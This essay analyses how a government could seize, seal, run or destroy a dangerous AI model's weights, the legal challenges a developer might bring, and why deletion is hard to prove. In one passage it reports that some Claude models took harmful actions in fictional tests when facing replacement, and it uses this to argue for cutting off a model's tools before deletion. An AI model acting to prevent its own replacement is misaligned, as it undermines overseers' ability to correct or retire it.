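The draft also distinguishes verification (checking that an erasure procedure finished properly) from validation (deciding whether it actually removed the data). A properly finished procedure might still leave data behind if the technician chose the wrong method or covered only part of the drive. A full certificate records the drive's serial number, the method, the tool and the person who checked the result. A custodian could produce one for every drive it found, but Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organization already knows where its sensitive data is, and the guidelines don't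 cover how to find it.

### Proving that no copy remains

Barnett considers finding every copy the unsolved part. A complete set of certificates would have to cover every checkpoint and every machine that held the weights during training. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would help, but they might not record a side-channel attack, in which someone infers the weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer has the easiest access to a copy and the most to gain from keeping one.

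Barnett argues that even if the developer has deleted every copy of a model, it could be infeasible to convince another country of this once that country knows the model exists. Foreign inspectors could watch technicians melt a thousand drives and still not know whether another drive holds a copy.

The problem is easier when a government only has to satisfy itself that no copies remain. It can search the developer's offices, compare its storage bills with its records and question engineers under oath. It can also offer rewards and legal protection to anyone who reveals a hidden copy. These methods can make a hidden copy less likely, but they do not prove that none exists.

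Suppose officials start with a 20 percent estimate that somebody at the company has hidden a copy. They carry out a search that would find such a copy 70 percent of the time, and it finds nothing. Their estimate should fall to 7 percent:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07.

If they then interview the staff, and the interviews would expose a hidden copy half the time, finding nothing again would lower the estimate to about 3.6 percent. That may be low enough for a domestic decision. The calculation assumes that the search and the interviews would miss copies for unrelated reasons, which would be wrong if one careful engineer had planned for both.

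A foreign government would learn much less. It might suspect that the United States had kept a copy, because a model dangerous enough to seize could also be useful to an army or an intelligence agency. The United States would announce that it had destroyed the model whether or not this was true, so the announcement should hardly change that suspicion. The American government knows more about its own conduct, though even the president might not know about every copy on a classified network.

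Neither government can rule out an earlier theft by a third country. An American search warrant cannot compel a search of a server in Beijing, and a spy agency that had stolen the weights would have reason to keep quiet. The domestic problem is therefore easier mainly for copies that the developer or its employees kept. To judge whether stolen copies exist, officials would have to rely on intelligence reports and on how well the developer had protected the model.

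### What the FTC's deletion orders required

The closest legal practice comes from the Federal Trade Commission, which has made several companies delete models built from improperly collected data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. The order required the company to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

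The FTC's 2021 settlement with the photo company Everalbum, *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, set a 90-day deadline and required the company to delete any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" from the face data of users of its app, Ever. An AI statute could use similar wording to cover fine-tuned, compressed and distilled versions of a seized model, which a list of exact files would miss.

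The settlement also let Everalbum keep material that a court or government agency required it to preserve, but the company had to describe what it kept and give the legal reason. Once the duty to preserve ended, Everalbum had 30 days to confirm under oath that it had deleted that material too. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights might prevent a company from destroying them, so Congress could add a similar exception.

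The company itself certified the deletion. The FTC told the World Privacy Forum, a privacy group that had commented on the settlement, that sworn statements, records and a compliance report would let the agency monitor the company. FTC staff could demand documents on ten days' notice and interview any employee who agreed, and the agency kept its usual power to compel evidence. But the order did not require an outside expert to search the company's computers.

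After the World Privacy Forum asked for the compliance report to be public, the FTC promised to release it without confidential business information, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, filed the report in May 2022, and its chief executive declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. The company attached more than 30 signed receipts from people given copies of the order, but covered the deletion in one sentence, saying it had submitted its statements on time. The public version includes no description of the erasure method, no list of copies and no mention of an outside check, though the FTC may have seen more in private.

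An inspection might not have proved deletion anyway. Before the order became final, Paravision said that it had already deleted the data and algorithms (Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*). An inspector who arrived later and found no models would have had to decide whether the company had deleted them all or moved one elsewhere. Paravision also kept selling face-recognition technology, which it said it had trained on other images.

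In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled claims that they had collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent. A federal court approved the order on March 3, according to the FTC. Here too, the companies certified their own compliance. They had 90 days to destroy models built from the children's data and confirm it under oath, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

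The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid went further by addressing copies held by other companies. The pharmacy chain had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said the system had wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of color. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. A custodian of AI weights would need a similar power over cloud companies. But ordering a company to delete its copy would not prove that it had done so, and the custodian would still have to check.

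The FTC used the remedy again in 2024, when its settlement with the antivirus company Avast required the deletion of browsing data that Avast had transferred to a subsidiary, and of the products and algorithms derived from that data. The agency may use the remedy less in future. Commissioner Mark Meador said people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures" but insisted that all options remained available, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement that required the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

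These settlements show that an agency can order a company to delete its models, and that company leaders will swear that they have done so. They are weak evidence of how a frontier developer would behave, because a company with billions of dollars at stake would have a much stronger motive to keep a copy than a small company whose photo app had already closed. The threat of a perjury charge may deter lying, but an executive could truthfully swear that she knew of no remaining copies when one was on a forgotten backup drive.

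### Sealing instead of destroying

A custodian could instead seal the weights by keeping one encrypted copy offline and splitting the key among several institutions. This would preserve evidence that investigators could use to test the developer's explanation of any harm the model had caused, and that the developer could use to show if officials had overreacted. Officials who had made an embarrassing mistake might prefer to destroy the weights, so the custodian should not make that decision alone.

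Researchers could also use a sealed model to find out why it had become dangerous and whether a proposed repair worked. Unlocking it for each set of experiments would create a risk of theft, but they could do the work on an isolated machine. Finally, a custodian can return sealed weights if the alarm proves false. Most alarms in the earlier capability-test example were false, so a government that destroyed every model that failed would mostly destroy safe ones.

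Destroying a seized copy of the weights has the large advantage that nobody can steal it afterward. It also removes the government's temptation to use the model. But it does nothing about hidden copies, and a developer that kept its chips and expertise could train a replacement.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of models it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave safety as one reason, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object. It also cited the value of old models for research, some users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

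Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights costs little to keep, because storage costs almost nothing compared with training. The promise does not bind a government, and most of Anthropic's reasons for it are weaker for a model that could help kill thousands of people. The safety reason still matters to a custodian. If a model may act to prevent its own replacement, technicians should cut off its tools and network access before anyone gives it information about plans to delete it.

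### How the choice depends on hidden copies

The case for destroying the sealed copy depends on whether a hidden copy exists. If none does, the sealed copy is the only one a thief could steal, and destroying it would end the danger from those weights. If a criminal already has the model, destroying the sealed copy gives little protection and deprives defenders of the best tool for studying what the criminal can do. Defenders could use the sealed copy to find the software flaws that the model would find, or to build filters that recognize its attacks.

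Let *h* be the chance that a hostile person already has a hidden copy, *t* the chance that a thief steals the sealed copy, and *d* the share of the damage that defenders could prevent by studying the sealed copy. Sealing adds a risk of theft that matters only when there is no hidden copy, and it helps defenders only when there is one. It is better than destruction when

*h* × *d* > (1 − *h*) × *t*,

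which is the same as *h* > *t* / (*t* + *d*).

Suppose the sealed copy has a 2 percent chance of theft, defenders could prevent 10 percent of the damage, and a hostile person with the model would cause $100 billion of damage. All of these numbers are assumptions. The expected losses would be:

| Chance of a hidden copy | Expected loss after destruction | Expected loss with sealing | Better choice |
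|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.0 billion | $2.9 billion | Destroy |
| 10% | $10.0 billion | $10.8 billion | Destroy |
| 30% | $30.0 billion | $28.4 billion | Seal |
| 50% | $50.0 billion | $46.0 billion | Seal |

Destroying the weights and sealing them have the same expected loss when the chance of a hidden copy is about 17 percent. Greater damage would not change that figure, because it would raise both losses in the same proportion. A thorough search that found no copy would strengthen the case for destruction, while evidence that a foreign spy had entered the developer's network would strengthen the case for sealing.

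If the 2 percent chance of theft applied each year, it would add up to about 18 percent over ten years, and sealing for that long would be justified only if the chance of a hidden copy exceeded 65 percent. Most of the useful research would probably happen in the first year or two, so a custodian could reasonably seal a model now, study it, and destroy it later. The example leaves out the value of the evidence and the possibility that the model is safe, which are both reasons to delay destruction.

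### The smallpox stocks

Governments have had a similar argument over whether to destroy the remaining samples of smallpox virus since the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. By the mid-1980s, the known samples were in two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow. Russia later moved its collection to Siberia. WHO's member states agreed in 1996 to destroy both collections in June 1999, but they postponed the date, and in 2002 they allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research without setting a new one.

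Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus wanted to develop better vaccines, tests and drugs in case the disease returned from a hidden stock or a laboratory. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, wanted to destroy the samples. He and others thought this would reduce the risk of an accident and make clear that nobody had a legitimate reason to possess the virus. The same argument could apply to a seized AI model. If the government had destroyed every authorized copy, anyone found running the model would have an illegal copy. To recognize the model, officials would need to keep a hash of its weights. They would also need a record of its answers to test questions, because even light fine-tuning would change the hash.

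Events later supported some of the worries on both sides. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, and tests showed that two contained live virus. The United States had run one of the two authorized collections for three decades without knowing these vials existed. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons program, said the Soviet Union had secretly developed smallpox as a weapon while it was an official custodian. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA, which suggested that destroying every smallpox sample would not prevent somebody from making more.

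Weights would be even harder to account for. A vial of virus needs careful storage, and growing more virus takes a laboratory and skilled staff, whereas anyone with access to a file can copy it perfectly. WHO inspectors can check conditions at the two known laboratories, but they cannot establish that no third collection exists. Similarly, an inspector at a government weight store could not rule out copies elsewhere, and there would be many more places to hide them.

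The smallpox debate also shows how a temporary research exception can last for decades. There is usually another useful experiment to do, and the people in charge of the stored material are often best placed to propose it. An AI custodian should therefore have to list its planned experiments when it seals the weights, and report publicly when each one is finished. The court or other body deciding the model's future could then ask for a specific reason to keep it.

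## What could the developer claim in court?

A developer whose weights the government had sealed, run or destroyed would almost certainly sue. If Congress had authorized the seizure, the developer could not win just by citing *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. It could still argue that officials should have held a hearing first, that the government owes it compensation, or that the seizure violated its freedom of speech.

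### Can officials seize first and hold a hearing later?

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. Bank supervision has long been an exception. On May 20, 1946, federal officials put a conservator in charge of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association without warning, alleging that its managers were running it unlawfully and unsafely. Shareholders sued, and a lower court ordered the conservator removed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947).

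Justice Robert Jackson, who later wrote the influential concurrence in the steel case, called it "drastic" to hold the hearing after the takeover. But he thought a savings institution could not keep its credit while officials investigated it, and the association had 14 days to demand a hearing once it was taken over. He also relied on the fact that supervisors had almost always acted this way and that the government had created, insured and aided such associations. Long Beach had accepted its charter under the law it was now attacking, and Jackson held that it could not keep the charter and reject the conditions.

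The urgency argument is even stronger for AI than for banks, because an employee could copy the weights in 13 minutes. Courts have accepted similar arguments outside banking. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without a prior hearing, partly because an owner who had been warned could have moved it out of reach.

Jackson's other reasons fit AI poorly. A developer needs no federal charter and has nothing like deposit insurance, so it has not accepted the possibility of a takeover in exchange for anything. The savings law barely said when officials could appoint a conservator, but Jackson allowed this because long practice and detailed regulations made the grounds clear. No such practice exists for AI, so a statute that let officials seize any "unsafe" model would be much easier to challenge, and Congress should list the grounds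 for seizure in detail.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American law could restrict dangerous AI, calls the due process concerns about requiring government approval for models negligible. But a seizure takes away something a company already has, while a company applying for approval is asking for something new. A court would probably still allow officials to halt a run or freeze the weights without a hearing if they held one within days. It would be less likely to let them destroy the weights first, because they could keep a sealed copy until a judge ruled, and no later hearing could undo the deletion.

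### When must the government pay?

The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. From May to October 1943, the government took over most of the country's coal mines to avert a strike. It flew the American flag at every mine, put up signs reading "United States Property!" and had mine officials run the business as its agents. One owner, Pewee Coal, sued to recover the $36,128.96 it lost over those months.

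In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed unanimously that the government's temporary seizure of a coal mine was a taking, but split five to four on whether the government owed the owner anything. The majority upheld an award of $2,241.26, which a lower court had traced mainly to a wage increase ordered by a government board. Pewee had not appealed to recover the rest of its losses. Justice Hugo Black's opinion, which three other justices joined, said that the owner of a business taken temporarily should normally receive the reasonable value of its use. It also said that the government is entitled to the profits and must bear the losses while it runs the business.

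The same protection covers movable property. A federal program required raisin growers to turn over part of their crop to the government. According to Justia's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court called this a clear physical taking. The Court also rejected the idea that the growers had voluntarily traded the raisins for a government benefit, because selling produce across state lines is not a benefit the government can withhold until growers waive their rights.

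Owners of seized banks usually get no compensation, because they accepted a government benefit. Federal officials took over Saratoga Savings and Loan, a California institution, in November 1989 and liquidated most of it the following June. In *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992), the Federal Circuit held that Saratoga had no right to keep the government out, because it had accepted the possibility of a takeover in return for deposit insurance. The court distinguished Saratoga from Pewee Coal, which was already producing coal when the government's takeover scheme "appeared suddenly".

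Two years later, in *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), the same court ruled against the owner of a New York bank that had failed after a surprise inspection set off rumors and then a run. The owner argued that the bank had been solvent and that the official who closed it had made a mistake. The Federal Circuit said that a mistake may support a due process claim but not a takings claim, and that the due process clause does not by itself require the government to pay. An AI developer in the same legal position could therefore prove that officials were wrong about the danger and still receive no money.

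Developers today look more like Pewee Coal than like Saratoga. A custody statute passed in 2027 would be a sudden change for a company that trained its model in 2026. Congress could weaken claims about later models by passing the statute before their training began, but advance notice may not be enough. The raisin growers won even though the program they challenged was decades old.

The government would have a better argument if it gave developers something valuable in return for accepting the possibility of custody. Congress could, for example, limit their liability for accidents, as it does for nuclear operators. Officials might also argue that permission to sell a hazardous product is a benefit. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court refused compensation for trade secrets that a pesticide maker had submitted to get a sales permit when it knew the government might disclose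 them. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished that case in *Horne* partly because raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. A model that officials had seized for its hacking ability would be more like a pesticide than like raisins.

### Halting, holding, operating and destroying

A halt order gives the developer the weakest takings claim, because the company keeps all its property. A court would consider the character of the government's action, its economic effect and how much it interfered with the owner's reasonable investment expectations. On the assumptions used earlier, idle chips might cost a large developer $432 million over 90 days, but owners often bear such losses from regulation. A halt with no end date would be easier to challenge.

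The developer has a better claim if the government takes custody of the weights. If the company has kept them secret, they are probably trade secrets. The Federal Circuit contrasted bank shares with trade secrets, which by definition include a right to exclude others. A custodian that locked the developer out would take away both that right and the use of the model. The government could answer that it was preventing harm and had no use for the weights itself. If officials only made a copy and let the developer keep using the model, the developer would lose much less, unless the copy leaked.

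The claim is strongest if the government operates the model. A custodian that served the developer's customers would be running the model much as the government ran Pewee's mine. Running the model privately to find software flaws would also be a use, although a court might have trouble putting a price on it.

The government may owe the developer less for destroying model weights than for using them, even though destruction does the developer more harm. On December 31, 1941, as Japanese troops were entering Manila, the US Army finished destroying oil terminals that belonged to Caltex and other companies. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed but refused to pay for the terminals. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines)* (1952) that the government owed nothing for the terminals because the Army had destroyed them without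 appropriating them for later use.

The Court compared this with pulling down a few houses to stop a fire, and with an earlier case in which soldiers in Cuba had destroyed a factory because they thought it harbored a contagious disease. It also recalled the Lord Mayor of London, who in 1666 refused to order forty wooden houses pulled down for fear of being held liable, after which half the city burned. The law gives officials some protection so that they do not hesitate as he did.

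A government that deleted a model minutes before thieves could take it would have a good argument under *Caltex*. The argument would be much weaker for a model it had held in a vault for a year, because the danger would no longer be imminent. If officials had run the model before deleting it, the government might owe compensation for that use, as the Army paid for the fuel. Justice William Douglas argued that the oil companies should be paid because the public should bear the cost of property sacrificed for the common good. But he noted that the terminals were not a public nuisance, which suggests that he might have treated a dangerous model differently.

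### What would a seized model be worth?

Courts normally award the property's market value at the time of the taking, a rule from a 1984 case cited in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). For an AI model, that value could be much higher or lower than what the developer spent.

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the finished model will sell for 18 months before a better one replaces it. It brings in $15 billion of revenue in the first six months, $10 billion in the next six and $5 billion in the last six. Serving customers costs 60 percent of revenue, leaving profits of $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion. These figures are assumptions. A court would want audited accounts for that model, because the revenue figures that AI companies announce are generally unaudited and cover all their products.

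If the government takes the model on the day of its release, the possible measures are:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the training run | $1 billion |
| Revenue lost during a six-month hold | $15 billion |
| Profit lost during a six-month hold | $6 billion |
| Market value if the government keeps or destroys the model, ignoring interest | $12 billion |

A six-month hold covers a third of the model's commercial life but takes half of its value, because the early months are the most profitable. Under the rule in *Pewee Coal*, the developer would ask for the value of six months' use. A company renting the model for those months would pay no more than $6 billion, the profit it could expect to make. The developer might ask for more if it could not cancel its chip contracts, since some of its costs would continue while its revenue stopped.

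The training cost would matter most for an unfinished or unreleased model, which has no sales record. The developer might prefer to cite its company valuation, such as the $1.4 trillion OpenAI was reportedly seeking in 2026, but that figure also covers staff, older models and future products, most of which the developer would still have.

A finding that the model is dangerous could sharply reduce the award, because a buyer pays only for what it can lawfully do with a model. Suppose a buyer expected to spend $1 billion and six months repairing the model, with a 50 percent chance that regulators would then allow its release. The most profitable six months would have passed, leaving $6 billion of possible profit. Half of that is $3 billion, so after subtracting the repair cost the model would be worth $2 billion, compared with $12 billion if nobody had found it dangerous. If no repair could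 make it lawful to release, it might be worth almost nothing.

The government would therefore save billions in compensation by finding a danger, which is a good reason for a judge to review the finding independently. A developer could also argue that officials should not be able to reduce compensation because of an alarm that turned out to be false. If the court agreed, the government would owe more after a false alarm.

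The AIG shareholders' case shows how such reasoning can reduce an award to zero. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the insurer $85 billion to keep it out of bankruptcy, and the government received 79.9 percent of its equity. Starr International, one of the largest shareholders, sued for more than $20 billion on behalf of itself and others. After a 37-day trial, a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve Act had not allowed the government to demand the shares. But he awarded nothing, because the shareholders' stock would have been worthless without the loan. The government had already sold its shares for a gain of at least $17.6 billion.

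On appeal, the shareholders lost even the ruling that the government had broken the law. The Federal Circuit held in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017) that any claim over the equity belonged to AIG, whose board had refused to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States* (2018).

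A profitable AI developer would be in a better position than AIG, since it would not have needed a rescue. But the government could argue that the developer would have earned nothing from the model anyway, because it was too dangerous to sell. Who may sue could be an even bigger problem. If an AI statute gave the custodian all the directors' powers, as the banking law does for the FDIC, the custodian could decide whether the company sued the government. The statute should leave that decision, and enough money to pay lawyers, with the old board.

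### Are weights speech?

Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. They rely on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which a researcher challenged export rules that required him to get a license before publishing his encryption program. Courts treated the source code, which programmers can read, as speech. But in 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states declined to extend this to object code, the version a machine runs.

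Mark and Scher think weights are more like object code, because engineers do not exchange ideas by discussing trillions of individual parameters. The algorithms used to train and run a model are probably protected, since people write, read and teach them. Mark and Scher acknowledge that *Bernstein* is not binding and that the law on software is unsettled.

The developer could reply that a model's function is to produce language, so the government cannot seize the functional part without also restricting expression. Seizing a newspaper's printing presses would plainly raise a First Amendment problem, even though the presses are only equipment. Two other appeals courts have recognized that computer code can be both functional and expressive. Mark and Scher themselves expect courts to protect text that people produce with a language model, as an amplified form of the users' own speech. The Supreme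 Court has also protected the right to receive speech, even foreign propaganda, so the model's users might have a claim of their own.

This reply is strong enough for a court to take seriously, but it would probably not defeat a seizure based on a model's hacking ability. One of those two decisions, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), still upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A judge might ask why the government could not block the dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model available. The government's case would be much weaker if officials had seized the model because they disliked its answers.

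A developer that had recently criticized the administration could claim that a seizure was retaliation, and that claim would not depend on whether weights are speech. Anthropic won on that ground in California against one of its supply-chain designations.

The government would face a much harder legal test if it tried to stop engineers from publishing what they know about training models than if it took custody of the weights. Mark and Scher describe a ban on releasing AI research as a classic prior restraint, meaning that the government forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

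### What a court could give back

If the developer won, a judge could order the custodian to unlock the weights, and customers might have the model back within hours. The judge could also order the government to delete its copy, but the developer could not verify the deletion.

A claim for money would take much longer to resolve. Golden Pacific's bank closed in 1985, and the company lost its takings case in 1994. The AIG suit lasted from 2011 to 2018. Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed to undo the profit sweep in *Collins v. Yellen* and waited 11 years for a jury to award them damages on another claim.

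No court could restore the developer's lead over rivals. If the ten best models are still separated by only four to five months of progress, a six-month hold would be long enough for several competitors to catch up. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 60 days to ask for judicial review, and the court would then need time to decide. By the time the developer won, customers might have rebuilt their software around another model and engineers might have left. Compensation based on the seized model's value would probably not cover the lost sales of its successor to those customers.

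A court also could not restore deleted weights, and repeating the training run would produce a somewhat different model, months late. Congress should therefore bar the custodian from destroying the last known copy until the developer's appeals are over, and require a judge to rule on the seizure itself within days. An exception for imminent theft would let the custodian destroy the weights to keep them from being stolen, as the Army destroyed oil facilities in Manila to keep them from the Japanese, but the custodian should have to prove the emergency to a judge afterward.
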